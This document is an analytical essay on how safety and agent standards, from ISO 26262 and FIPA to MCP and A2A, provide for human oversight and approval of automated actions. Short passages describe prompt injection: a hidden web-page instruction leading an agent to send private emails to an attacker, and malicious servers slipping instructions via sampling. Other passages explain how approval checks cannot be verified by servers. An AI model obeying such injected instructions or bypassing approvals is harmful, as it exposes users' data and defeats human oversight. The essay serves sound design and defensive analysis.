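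A failure rate of one in ten corresponds to the 90% threshold for C2 in ISO 26262. The 99% threshold for C1 assumes people are ten times as reliable as process engineers usually assume an operator to be. This can be reasonable, since drivers brake and steer all day, while a plant operator may see a particular alarm once in a career. It is harder to justify for someone who only watches the car drive.

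### Safety cases that don't start with a driver

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim, and have it independently assessed. UL 4600 lists topics the argument must address but leaves much of the choice of tests and methods to the manufacturer. It doesn't calculate a safety level from what a driver could do.

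The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network based in Britain, takes a similar approach in its guidance on autonomous systems of all kinds. It sets objectives and expects developers to show they have met them. One objective is that safety-related demands on people must be reasonable, because "a system cannot be made safe by asking people to perform unreasonable actions". What is reasonable depends on the people involved, so a task for any member of the public should be easier than one for selected and trained staff. Other objectives cover suitable interfaces and training.

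The guidance also points out that engineers have often relied on people to handle combinations of faults. Autonomy changes those people's jobs, so the machine may have to handle more faults by itself. For the empty delivery van, engineers would have to find every place where the old design depended on a driver and decide what should happen there without one.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2020) did not distinguish between more and less critical systems in its earlier edition. The 2022 edition lets developers adjust the effort and evidence for each objective, but not drop any objective. Having a remote operator might therefore justify fewer tests of the van's steering, but the developer would still have to meet the objective that demands on the operator be reasonable.

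A weakness of safety cases is that their quality depends on who writes and reviews them. Two engineers who agree that a fault is S3, E4 and C2 will both arrive at ASIL C, but they could easily disagree about whether a demand on an operator is reasonable. The Club acknowledges that it uses words such as "appropriate" and expects developers to justify their interpretations. It also doesn't yet regard its objectives as proven in use.

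### Time, information and means

In all these methods, credit for human intervention makes sense only if the person has enough time, the right information and the means to act, because the intervention fails if any of these is missing.

If a steering fault takes a car across the centre line in one second, a driver with hands on the wheel may correct it, but one who first has to look up and find the wheel probably won't. The operator of the mine-clearing vehicle has 30 seconds to react and a working cut-off, but neither will help if the camera doesn't show the soldiers standing behind the vehicle.

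The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes an accident in which the crew lacked the means to intervene. Their aircraft had landed, but software designed to prevent misuse of the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, wrongly stopped the crew from using them. The aircraft ran off the runway and people died.

A quick estimate can also miss how these conditions combine. Suppose 90% of drivers would have enough time to respond to a fault, 90% would understand the warning and 90% would be able to make the correction. Each figure alone would be high enough for C2, but if they are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of drivers would succeed, which makes the hazard C3.

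### How strong the evidence must be

Defenders of these standards can reply that engineers already have to justify relying on people. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to check that each safety measure they select works. It ranks warning devices fourth out of five kinds of measure, and training and procedures last. It advises against relying only on training, procedures, signs and protective equipment for catastrophic and critical hazards. ISO 26262 requires engineers to specify any driver actions that a safety goal depends on, and the controls the driver will need.

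This reply is largely right about what the documents demand, but the evidence they accept varies widely in strength. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme may check a safety measure through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, as appropriate. A trial in which crews have to stop unexpected launches would qualify, but an analysis of how long crews should take to stop them might qualify too. Electronic Design notes that an ISO 26262 rating also rests on many assumptions. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example ratings for systems that control a vehicle's motion. These can help manufacturers rate similar faults consistently, but they don't show that a particular car's drivers can cope with those faults.

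Tests with drivers give better evidence, and a manufacturer can use the percentages in ISO 26262 to work out how many drivers a test needs. If the true success rate were p, the probability that all n drivers in a trial would avoid the crash would be pⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least p after a trial with no failures, the manufacturer needs enough drivers to make pⁿ 0.05 or less.

| Drivers tested, all successful | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
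|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

A trial with 20 drivers, a common size in the car industry, doesn't quite establish C2 by this measure, even without a failure. A single failure raises the number of drivers needed for C2 from 29 to 46. C1 needs about 300 drivers without a failure, so engineers who choose it are usually relying on judgment or on long experience with similar faults. That may be enough for a fault such as a radio that suddenly gets louder, but it is weak support for lowering a steering fault's rating from ASIL D to B.

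The people in the trial also have to resemble the system's users. Drivers who know they are in a steering test will be unusually alert, so the trial should include unexpected faults after a long uneventful stretch. Some committees have begun to prescribe specific tests. iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026) describes a new international standard that sets manoeuvres for testing controllability in steer-by-wire systems, which have no mechanical shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

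The evidence can also go out of date. A software update that makes the lane-centring system correct its path more sharply could leave drivers less time to react. The manufacturer would then have to repeat the trial or show that the change doesn't matter. If a system is updated often, it may be cheaper to assume that nobody will intervene and develop the software to the stricter level from the start.

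## Did the first software agent standards leave the human out?

The first standards for software agents gave most of the supervision to software. A person could still direct, approve or stop an agent, but usually only if a developer added the means. Engineers who rate a steering fault have to estimate what a driver could do about it. The drafters of the agent standards never had to make that estimate, because they were setting message formats and management functions rather than testing levels. The one specification devoted to people and agents became obsolete in less than two years and had no successor.

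In the 1990s, a software agent was a program that carried out a task for someone, such as finding a meeting time or buying network capacity, by exchanging messages with other programs. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities founded in 1996, wrote the main standards for such agents. In an early description of its aims, FIPA (1997) expected agents to pursue goals that came from humans or other agents.

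### Who supervises a FIPA agent

FIPA's *Agent Management Specification* (2000) describes an agent platform, the computers and support software on which agents run. Every platform must have a Directory Facilitator and an Agent Management System (AMS). The Directory Facilitator works like the yellow pages, where agents advertise their own services and search for those of others. It can't start or stop an agent.

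Each platform has exactly one Agent Management System (AMS), and every agent must register with it to get a valid identifier. The AMS creates and deletes agents, controls which outside agents may join, and oversees agents moving to or from the platform. It also maintains each agent's life cycle, the set of states an agent can be in and the permitted changes between them.

| Change | What happens | Who can start it |
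|---|---|---|
| Suspend | The agent pauses | The agent or the AMS |
| Resume | A suspended agent continues | Only the AMS |
| Wait | The agent enters a waiting state | Only the agent |
| Wake up | A waiting agent continues | Only the AMS |
| Move | A mobile agent leaves for another platform | Only the agent |
| Execute | A mobile agent starts running again | Only the AMS |
| Quit | The agent shuts down gracefully | The AMS can request it, but the agent may ignore the request |
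| Destroy | The agent stops by force | Only the AMS, and the agent can't ignore it |

"Quit" is the only function that every agent must support, but an agent may ignore it. Pairing it with "destroy" is sensible because an agent halfway through paying for a ticket can finish the payment before it shuts down, while the AMS can still end an agent that is faulty or malicious.

Suppose a travel company's booking agent starts buying duplicate tickets and an employee notices. If the platform's maker has supplied a console, the employee can have the AMS suspend or destroy the agent. But FIPA leaves the platform's internal design to developers, so a platform can conform to the standard without having a console. The AMS might also act on its own rules, with no employee involved.

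FIPA requires every agent to have at least one owner, which can be a person or an organisation, but the specification gives owners no powers. The AMS must offer five functions: registering an agent, removing or changing its registration, searching the register, and supplying a description of the platform. None of these lets an owner suspend or stop an agent.

The gap matters most for agents that move between platforms. If the booking agent travels to a hotel chain's platform to negotiate room prices, the AMS there represents the hotel chain's authority. The hotel chain can destroy the agent, but the travel company that owns it may have to telephone the hotel chain to request this.

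### Could an owner approve or refuse an action?

An owner might instead control an agent by approving its actions beforehand, and FIPA's messages come close to providing for this. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) lists 22 standard message types, including "propose", "accept-proposal" and "reject-proposal". The booking agent could propose a purchase to a program that represents its owner, then wait for the program to accept or reject it. Developers can also nest one exchange inside another, so that an agent seeks authorisation elsewhere before acting on a request.

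This would be an approval step, but an agent doesn't have to use it. Any agent can answer a proposal, so the approver is interchangeable, like the sender of the warehouse robots' STOP message. When a hotel's program receives an acceptance, the message type doesn't indicate whether a traveller read the offer or a program applied a price limit.

The rules also do little to make an agent respect the answer. FIPA defines each message type by the conditions that must hold before an agent sends it and by the effect the sender intends. Poslad explains that a conforming sender must respect those conditions, but the receiver need not bring about the effect. An agent that bought the ticket after a rejection might break the rules of the wider exchange, but it would not violate the definition of the message. The standard exchange for proposals also has no provision for cancelling, so an owner who approved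 a purchase by mistake would need another way to withdraw the approval.

FIPA's members knew that authority was a problem. In October 1997, Caprile, Mamdani and Nishida reported in *FIPA’s Third Call for Proposals* that work on an "order" message had shown that FIPA needed to define what entitles one agent to give orders to another. Ten years later, Poslad still found no "permissive or prohibitive" messages for authorising access to a platform's components. FIPA had discussed defining messages through deontic logic, which deals with what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory, but this never led to a standard.

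### The history of Part 8

FIPA did try to standardise how people and agents interact. The 1997 call described the human user as "an important part of the physical world" for some agents and asked for three kinds of technology:

- User profiles, with standard fields such as occupation, logs of the user's behaviour, and models of the user's knowledge, habits and intentions.
- Links with personal services such as email and news.
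- Interaction in natural language, possibly combined with non-verbal communication.

Most of this would help an agent understand its user, whereas an overseer needs to understand the agent. Other parts of the call came closer to oversight. For manufacturing, Caprile and colleagues wanted users to delegate responsibilities, receive notices and give direction when an agent asked for it. For network management, they wanted logs of agents' actions so that engineers could reconstruct faults.

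The resulting specification, FIPA 98 Part 8, Human-Agent Interaction, appeared in October 1998. It was normative, so it set rules for conforming systems, while FIPA's application documents only offered guidance. *FIPA's Fifth Call for Proposals* (Mamdani and Steiner, 1998) summarises its two services. The User Dialog Management Service connected agents to user interface software. An agent could send a message in FIPA's language, and the service would handle the exchange with the person, for instance through a window on a screen. The User Personalization Service maintained a model of the user, based on what the user stated or what the service learned by observation.

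A dialogue service of this kind could have carried approval requests from one company's agent to another company's screen. The summary does not indicate that Part 8 required agents to make them.

Mamdani and Steiner also list issues that the drafters had not resolved and hoped to cover in 1999. The drafters wanted better privacy controls and a way to identify users who had no user ID. They invited proposals on "levels of autonomy between agents and users", which they thought particularly important for a service that learns. They also wanted to investigate interactions that the user starts, because they weren't sure whether the existing actions covered them. This last gap is serious for oversight because a person who can only answer an agent's questions cannot interrupt an agent that doesn't ask any.

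*Results of Durham* (Chiariglione, 1998) set out a plan to revise the 1998 specifications three times during 1999 and publish version 2.0 that October. But FIPA's (2001) catalogue entry for Part 8 is for version 1.0. It lists the document as obsolete from August 2000 and gives "None" under "Superseded by".

Part 8's listing as obsolete isn't evidence that FIPA had decided people no longer mattered. *Obsolete Status* (2001) defines an obsolete specification as one that FIPA considered unnecessary, perhaps because technology or other standards had changed, and members could vote to revive it. FIPA (2000) also declared its whole 1997 and 1998 collections obsolete when it moved to a new set. But unlike the agent management and personal assistance documents, Part 8 had no replacement.

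The listing gives no reason, but the drafters may have found too few users for Part 8 or decided that applications should handle its subject. Or they may have run short of people, since Mamdani and Steiner had warned that FIPA might not have the staff for everything on its 1999 list. Interest in the subject later returned, and by 2007, according to Poslad, a FIPA working group was preparing extra message types for communication with humans.

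### Permission to attend a meeting

The clearest approval step in FIPA's work is in its *Personal Assistant Specification* (FIPA, 2000), which describes an agent that acts like a secretary. A committee chair might ask the agent to arrange a two-hour meeting. It then negotiates a time and place with the other members' assistants and consults travel agents' programs about flights.

The specification suggests that the assistant could then ask the chair for permission to commit to the meeting. Once the chair agrees, the assistant commits and reports back. A separate interface agent translates between the assistant's messages and speech, text or graphics, so the chair doesn't need to know FIPA's message language.

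The user could also set a "degree of delegation authority". The chair might let the assistant accept meetings in the same building without asking, but require permission for anything that involves a flight. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the flight would be at level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and the local meeting at level 7, where it acts and then reports. The user could therefore set the amount of oversight according to how serious a mistake would be.

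But FIPA introduces these exchanges with the words "could be", which are weaker than a recommendation. An assistant could accept every meeting without asking its user and still follow the specification on this point. The list of exchanges doesn't define the degrees of delegation either, so a setting in one company's product might have no equivalent in another's.

These documents were still experimental. FIPA's page *Standard Status Specifications* (2001) listed no specifications. FIPA later promoted a core set to full standard status, and Poslad describes that core as covering messages, patterns of exchange and platform services. That description omits the permission exchange for meetings and leaves communication with people to future work. The general "propose", "accept-proposal" and "reject-proposal" messages did survive, and a developer could use them to build an approval step.

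### The US Army's reference model

The Agent Systems Reference Model, which Dugan and colleagues developed with a US Army research centre, was meant to describe any agent system, including those that followed FIPA. It has seven functions. The last column of the table gives ways a person could take part, though the model doesn't require any of them.

| Function | What it covers | What a person could do |
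|---|---|---|
| Agent administration | Creating, instructing, inspecting and terminating agents, and controlling their resources | Give orders or stop an agent |
| Security and survivability | Identifying who requests an action, deciding whether to permit it, and enforcing the decision | Approve or refuse requests |
| Mobility | Moving agents between host programs | Decide whether an agent may move |
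| Conflict management | Preventing, detecting and resolving clashes between agents | Arbitrate |
| Messaging | Transferring information among agents | Exchange messages through an interface |
| Logging | Recording events for later inspection | Investigate a failure |
| Directory services | Finding and accessing shared resources | Look up what is available |

This list contains nearly everything an overseer would need. It separates the decision to authorise an action from the mechanism that enforces the decision, so an agent couldn't simply ignore a refusal. But the model doesn't specify who decides. An agent's orders can come from human operators or from other agents, as with the JAUS commander. Under Dugan and colleagues' definition, an autonomous agent also need not comply with commands from others.

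In the model, administration allocates resources to agents, including processors, bandwidth and user interfaces, so an agent may receive permission to use a screen. NASREM, by contrast, had an operator interface at every level so that a person could enter commands.

None of this shows that Dugan and colleagues wanted to remove people. They set out to describe existing systems without recommending a design, and they accepted that some systems would lack some of the seven functions. Their description covered both supervised and unsupervised systems, so it couldn't require a supervisor.

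The reference architecture that followed was also descriptive. For each function, Nguyen and colleagues planned to write a small program in each of three existing toolkits, trace which parts of the code ran, and record the patterns the toolkits shared and where they differed. One toolkit, JADE, implemented FIPA's specifications. This method bases the architecture on evidence but carries over any omission the toolkits share. If none of them had an approval step, the architecture wouldn't have one either, even if nobody had decided against it.

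In the example Nguyen and colleagues published, the diagram for mobility shows the container, the program that hosts the agent, as the actor that orders an agent to move or copy itself. A person could be giving the container instructions, but the diagram doesn't show one. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the view of the system intended for administrators and deployment teams. That view mainly shows how software is installed on hardware, so its absence is only weak evidence about oversight.

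### Two designs that gave people a place

IBM began working on autonomic computing in 2001, when it feared that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer. Its answer was the autonomic manager, software that manages other software according to objectives set by administrators. The autonomic manager works in a repeating cycle. For example, it might monitor a database, work out why the database has slowed down, plan a change to its memory settings and carry out the change.

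In slides from IBM (2004), a manager connects to whatever it manages through a manageability interface. The sensor side of the interface supplies information, such as the state and configuration of a database, and the manager makes changes through the effector side. The two sides correspond to the understanding and control that Gaube and colleagues expect an overseer to have.

IBM's engineers then applied the same interface to the manager itself. The patent application *Sharing System Management Responsibility with an Autonomic Manager* (Britton, Butler and colleagues, 2007) describes a "manual manager" that can monitor and control an autonomic manager. For example, an administrator could use it to see that the autonomic manager keeps changing the memory settings and tell it to stop. FIPA's AMS supervises agents in a similar way, but its specification has no matching interface for a person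 to supervise the AMS.

The sharing works in both directions. Britton and colleagues also make the manual manager a resource that can itself be monitored and controlled, so software could, in principle, keep track of work that an administrator has taken on. UMBC ebiquity's *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers* (2004) announces a talk about IBM's administration console. In the arrangement it describes, people would delegate activities to autonomic managers, maintain oversight and take back control. The patent application and the talk are good evidence of what IBM's engineers intended, but not of how often customers used these features.

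By contrast, the policy services in KAoS, an agent toolkit, let people set limits on what agents may do. For example, an administrator might write a rule that forbids a booking agent to spend more than €500 without approval. The rule is a judgment made in advance, like a commander's choice of search area under Directive 3000.09, so it can go out of date.

KAoS also shows that FIPA's design was compatible with limits set by people. Poslad reports that the toolkit implemented a Java programming interface based on FIPA's abstract architecture. Its developers could therefore follow FIPA for communication between agents and add their own ways for people to restrict those agents.

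### Why the human role stayed small

FIPA wanted agents from different makers to work together, and it tested this in 1999 and 2001 by connecting three toolkits. This aim explains its detailed rules on names, directories and message formats. It also partly explains the missing human role, since two agents can exchange offers correctly whether or not anyone is watching. But Caprile and colleagues counted humans among the four things an agent could interact with, along with other agents, ordinary software and the physical world. By FIPA's own account, the connection between an agent and a person was a proper subject for a standard.

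Another explanation is that early agents had narrow tasks. FIPA's examples included recommending television programmes, planning trips and scheduling meetings, where a mistake would usually waste an evening or a fare. An approval step for every choice of programme would have made the agent pointless. But FIPA's network agents negotiated prices for telephone and video connections, and its calls for proposals covered electronic payments, factory machinery and video surveillance. A faulty agent in any of these could do serious damage, so narrow tasks are at best a partial excuse.

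The documents best fit the view that oversight was left to each application. The permission exchange is in the personal assistant specification, and FIPA's travel specification has its own section on the human-agent interface. Toolkit developers also did some of the work. An early European trial of FIPA's specifications found little support for monitoring platforms and tracing faults, and Poslad notes that toolkits later added tools for this. A meeting scheduler and a factory controller need different screens and different rules about when to ask the user, so a single procedure for both would probably have worked badly.

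Leaving human oversight entirely to the application causes problems when agents from different companies interact, which is the situation FIPA was created to handle. A hotel might hold a room while an assistant waits for its user's approval, but only if the assistant can explain the delay in terms the hotel's agent recognises. Without a standard message for this, each pair of companies has to agree on one.

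Applications differed in how they needed to configure their agents, so Mamdani and Steiner proposed "standard hooks", common points of access that any company's configuration tool could use, rather than a standard tool. FIPA could have handled human approval in a similar way, by making an approval request one of these hooks and letting each application decide which actions needed it.

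## What do designs and protocols for language-model agents say about oversight?

Most early designs for language-model agents have no component for a human overseer. The two main protocols that now connect agents to tools and to each other do let a program pause and request an answer, which is close to the standard mechanism for approvals that FIPA could have defined. But the requesting program usually can't determine whether a person answered.

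### Blueprints for agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) organises the parts of an agent around ideas from psychology. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, drew a simpler and widely copied diagram for the blog post *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (2023). Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's science agency CSIRO, produced a reference architecture, *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), and then the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024). Two designs from industry followed in 2025: OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* and the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, a method for finding security threats that includes a reference architecture.

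| Blueprint | Main parts | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | Working and long-term memory, a set of actions, a decision cycle | As someone the agent can talk to |
| Weng | Planning, memory, tools | Not shown |
| Lu and colleagues | Goal creation, memory, planning, execution, safeguards such as guardrails | As the user whose goals the agent pursues |
| Liu and colleagues | 18 patterns, covering goals, planning, review, cooperation and guardrails | As one possible reviewer of a plan |
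| OpenAI | A model, tools, instructions | As a backstop for repeated failures and high-risk actions |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers, from the underlying models to the market of finished agents | No layer of their own |

Sumers and colleagues discuss dangerous actions and give the terminal command that deletes files as an example. They suggest studying and restricting the set of actions an agent has. The developer then decides in advance whether the agent can delete anything, and nobody gets a chance to refuse a particular deletion.

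Liu and colleagues come closer to describing an overseer in a pattern called human reflection, in which a person comments on the agent's plan and the agent revises it. But two related patterns give the same job to the agent itself or to other agents, so the reviewer doesn't have to be a person. OpenAI's guide goes further by advising developers to involve a person before the agent takes sensitive, irreversible or costly actions.

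Weng was explaining how agents work, not how to supervise them, but a developer who builds only what the diagram shows will have a program that plans and acts without ever waiting for a person.

### How a tool call works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects language models to outside tools and data. The Model Context Protocol overview names three participants. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. A client is a connector inside the host. A server is a service that offers tools, for example one that can list and delete files. A tool call has four steps:

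1. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs.
2. The host gives this list to the model, which chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the server a call containing the tool's name and those inputs.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

An approval step fits most naturally between steps 2 and 3, when the host has the model's proposed tool call but nothing has reached the server. A second could come at the start of step 4, because the server can hold the call and send a question before running the tool.

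Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification's page on tool calls, says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" them. Just before this, it says that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The two statements are compatible because a host can let a person refuse a call through a pop-up, a command line or a spoken question. But since the specification only recommends human involvement, a host with a good reason can run every call without asking and still conform.

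The overview sounds stricter, but it does not make approval mandatory. The sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" uses a lower-case "must", and the overview defines the word as binding only when capitalised. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asks developers, with a capitalised SHOULD, to build consent into their applications.

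The security rules for tools are also stricter for servers than for clients. Servers MUST check inputs, control access and limit how often clients call them. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them and keep a log, so all the rules here that involve a person are recommendations.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The Model Context Protocol's recommendation about denying tool calls has the same wording in the November 2024 and July 2026 versions. The revisions in between added ways to describe risky tools and to ask the user questions.

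| Revision | Changes that affect the user's part |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Recommends that a person can deny tool calls and sampling requests |
| March 2025 | Adds hints about whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it |
| June 2025 | Adds elicitation, a way for servers to ask the user for information |
| November 2025 | Lets elicitation send the user to a web page, and lets sampling requests include tools |
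| July 2026 | Changes how servers ask questions, and deprecates sampling |

Elicitation is MCP's closest equivalent to a standard approval request. In form mode, the server sends a message and a short form, which could be a single yes-or-no question. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three replies. "Accept" means the user explicitly approved and submitted the form, "decline" means the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" means the user closed the window without choosing. This is more careful than Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, which treats silence as consent.

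Several of the rules for elicitation are mandatory. The client MUST show which server sent the request, provide clear ways to decline and cancel, and let users check and change their answers before sending them. The server MUST handle a refusal. But clients don't have to support elicitation, and a server MUST NOT send these requests to a client that hasn't declared support for them. If a file server needs a user to confirm a deletion and the client doesn't support elicitation, the server has to refuse the deletion, get confirmation another way or proceed without it.

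Default answers in the form can also weaken the approval. A server may set them, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in before showing the form. With a badly designed server, the user could therefore see a "delete these files" box that is already ticked.

The July 2026 revision changed how a server asks the user for input. Earlier, the server had to keep a connection open while it waited for a reply. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends its first response with a request for input, and the client later repeats the original call with the answers attached. This affects which servers can ask for approval. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase explains that its server keeps no record between requests, which had made elicitation hard to support. With the new method,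 Supabase's tools can ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

The same revision requires servers to request user input only while they are processing a client's request, which was previously a recommendation. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say this means users never get a prompt "out of nowhere". Each question therefore traces back to something the user or the agent started. However, a server that detects a problem an hour after a deletion can't use elicitation to warn the user.

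### What happened to the review of sampling

In sampling, the usual direction of a request is reversed: a server asks the client to run the host's language model on its behalf, perhaps to summarise files the server has found. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) shows two points of human review. The user sees the server's prompt before it goes to the model and can edit or refuse it, and sees the model's output before it goes back to the server. Both reviews are recommendations, though the overviews of November 2024 and November 2025 also said, with a lower-case "must", that users must approve any sampling request.

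In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated sampling, so it still works but new products should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) still recommends human review and will do so for as long as the feature remains, which will be at least a year. The draft overview for the 2026 revision had already dropped the principle about approving sampling requests. In 2024 a client was supposed to return an error when the user rejected a request, but now it need not reply, so the server may be unable to tell a refusal from a lost connection.

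Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives reasons for deprecating sampling. Few clients had ever supported it, partly because a correct version needed human approval, a way to choose models and protection against misuse. Van Gent also expects removing it to improve security, since a malicious server could use sampling to slip instructions to the user's model or extract private data.

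The suggested replacement is for servers to call a model provider directly. The server's prompt then no longer passes through the host, so the user cannot read it. If the file server sends the contents of a folder to an outside model to decide what counts as old, the user may never learn of it. The practical loss is probably small because few clients offered the review, and the user can still refuse the tool call that starts the process. But no other part of MCP replaces the review.

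### The states of an Agent2Agent task

MCP mostly connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give work to another, which may belong to a different company. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, describes four basic objects in A2A. An Agent Card identifies an agent and describes what it can do. A Task is a unit of work, a Message carries text or data, and an Artifact is what the task produces.

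Each task has a state, and A2A's *Life of a Task* divides the states that stop work into interrupted and terminal ones.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has the task |
| Working | The remote agent is doing it |
| Input-required | Work has paused until the client sends more input |
| Auth-required | Work has paused until the client supplies further credentials |
| Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | The task is over and can't resume |

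In the A2A protocol, a remote agent would use the input-required state to ask for approval. The client answers by sending another message about the same task. The A2A specification describes the client as an application or agent working "on behalf of a user or another system", so the answer can come from a person or a program. BeeAI's documentation for ACP, a similar protocol, is more explicit. It compares the pause with a human in the loop but adds that "the Client does not need to be human".

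Products built on A2A allow either a person or software to answer when an agent asks for input. AG2's *Advanced* guide for its agent toolkit describes a function that runs whenever a remote agent needs input. The example waits for someone to type a reply, but a developer supplies the function and could have it return "yes" every time. Workato's *Resume a task*, a guide for business automation software, says a workflow can send the question to a person as a ticket or chat message, or answer it directly if it already has the information.

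It is often sensible for the client to answer an agent's question without involving a person. If the agent asks which currency to use, for example, the order form may contain the answer. But "Which currency?" and "May I delete these files?" put the task into the same state, so the client has to work out from the message which questions need a person.

### Deleting files through both protocols

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up old files on a company's shared drive, and the model decides to delete a folder named "2023 reports". In this example, the drive's MCP server marks its delete_file tool, which accepts folders, as destructive.

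The host can show the user the tool and folder names before it sends the call. If the user refuses, the host doesn't send it. The server receives the same message whether the user agreed or the host didn't ask. That message names the tool and the folder, but no field records whether anyone approved the call.

The server can delete the folder immediately. As a precaution, it can instead check the contents first and return a request for input, stating that the folder holds 214 files, 12 of which changed last week. The host's first dialogue showed the user only the folder name. The client displays the request as a form, the user accepts, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer.

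The server may also have sent a block of data for the client to return with the answer, such as a record of which folder the question was about. If that data affects whether the deletion may go ahead, the server MUST protect it against tampering and reject an altered version. It SHOULD also tie the data to the user, the original request and a short time limit, so that an approval for "2023 reports" can't be used for "2026 contracts". Someone could still use the approval twice within the time limit, so a server that needs each approval to work only once has to check that itself.

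If the user declines, the server has to handle the refusal, and the specification suggests offering alternatives. It doesn't explicitly require that the files stay where they are, although any reasonable developer would read it that way.

In A2A, the assistant might instead pass the job to the storage company's own agent. The task goes from submitted to working while that agent searches the drive. The agent finds the 214 files, changes the state to input-required and asks whether to delete them. The assistant can pass the question to the user or answer it itself. After a "yes", the task returns to working and then moves to completed. If the storage company's agent never asks, the assistant may learn of the deletion only from the finished result.

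The two protocols can also form a chain if the storage company's agent uses MCP to reach the drive. The MCP host is then the storage company's software, which the user at the other end of the A2A connection doesn't operate directly. A question from the drive reaches that user only if the storage agent turns it into an input-required task and the assistant displays it, and any program along the way could answer it before the user sees it.

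The table shows which safeguards in this example appear in the messages, where the other side can check them.

| Safeguard | Rule | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The host lets the user refuse an MCP tool call | SHOULD | No |
| The MCP server asks before deleting | MAY | Yes, the client receives the question |
| The MCP server asks only clients that support elicitation | MUST | Yes |
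| The client shows who is asking and offers a way to decline | MUST | No |
| The MCP server rejects altered approval data | MUST, if the data affects authorisation | Partly, by sending altered data as a test |
| The A2A agent pauses for approval | Its developer decides | Yes, the client sees the state |
| A person gives the A2A answer | Not required | No |

Even a MUST requirement relies on the host application to comply when it concerns what the user sees. An inspector could test the application by running it and watching what it displays, but a server in the middle of a job has access only to the messages, so it cannot check the display.

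### Why the maintainers leave approval to applications

In the Model Context Protocol, a server can label its own tools with hints about their risk. A March 2026 post from the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the most common use of these hints, in which a host asks for confirmation before running a destructive tool but not a read-only one. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, so a cautious host would ask for confirmation before running it.

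A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients MUST treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". The maintainers let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company can rely on the labels from a file server it runs itself, but someone who installs an unknown server from the internet should not rely on that server's labels.

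The host can also better assess the risk of combining tools. A tool that searches email may be harmless by itself, but if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, a hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent find private emails and send them to an attacker. The email server receives only the search request, while the host connects to all three tools and can require approval before the agent sends the message.

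A third reason is that users want different things. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents find confirmations disruptive and prefer sandboxing, which limits the damage an agent can do. Large companies want richer labels and more control. Requiring approval for every call would be useless for an agent that tidies temporary files overnight in a sandbox, and its developer would probably automate the approvals.

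These are good reasons not to prescribe when to ask. The maintainers also argue that access controls, network controls or a sandbox should enforce anything that must be guaranteed. A server without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever the host or the user does. This protects more strongly than a dialogue, but it doesn't help with files the agent is sometimes supposed to delete.

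Leaving the choice to hosts works only if they choose carefully. According to the maintainers, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions, and none of them shows the labels in its approval prompts. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April 2026 to work on the labels, lists how they relate to human-in-the-loop requirements as an open question.

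### The server can't tell who approved

*MCP needs an approval button*, a post by a blogger writing as simianwords, argues that a server should be able to verify that a person saw and approved the exact action, such as buying flight tickets, deleting a folder or destroying a database table. With verified approval, the agent couldn't make the change alone "no matter how hard it tries".

Neither protocol provides this. The shared drive's server receives the same "accept" message whether the user read the list of 214 files, clicked without looking, or had a host that accepts everything. The specification defines "accept" as a choice by the user, so a host that sends it automatically misuses the reply, but the server cannot detect this. FIPA's acceptance message likewise didn't show whether a traveller or a program had agreed to a price.

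If the user owns both the files and the host, a host that skips the question mainly harms the person who chose it, so in many cases the omission hardly matters. It matters much more for a shared drive, where one employee's host can delete everyone's reports without confirmation, and for a company that must later show who authorised a deletion.

A server can already get somewhat better evidence of the user's confirmation through elicitation's web-page mode. It sends the user a link to its own site, where the user logs in and confirms. The client MUST show the full address and MUST NOT open it without the user's explicit consent. It also has to open the page so that the model can't read it or see what the user types. The server MUST verify the identity of whoever opens the page. This would show that the confirmation came from the right account, and a dishonest host couldn't simply invent it,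 but an agent that controls the user's browser through another tool might still click the button.

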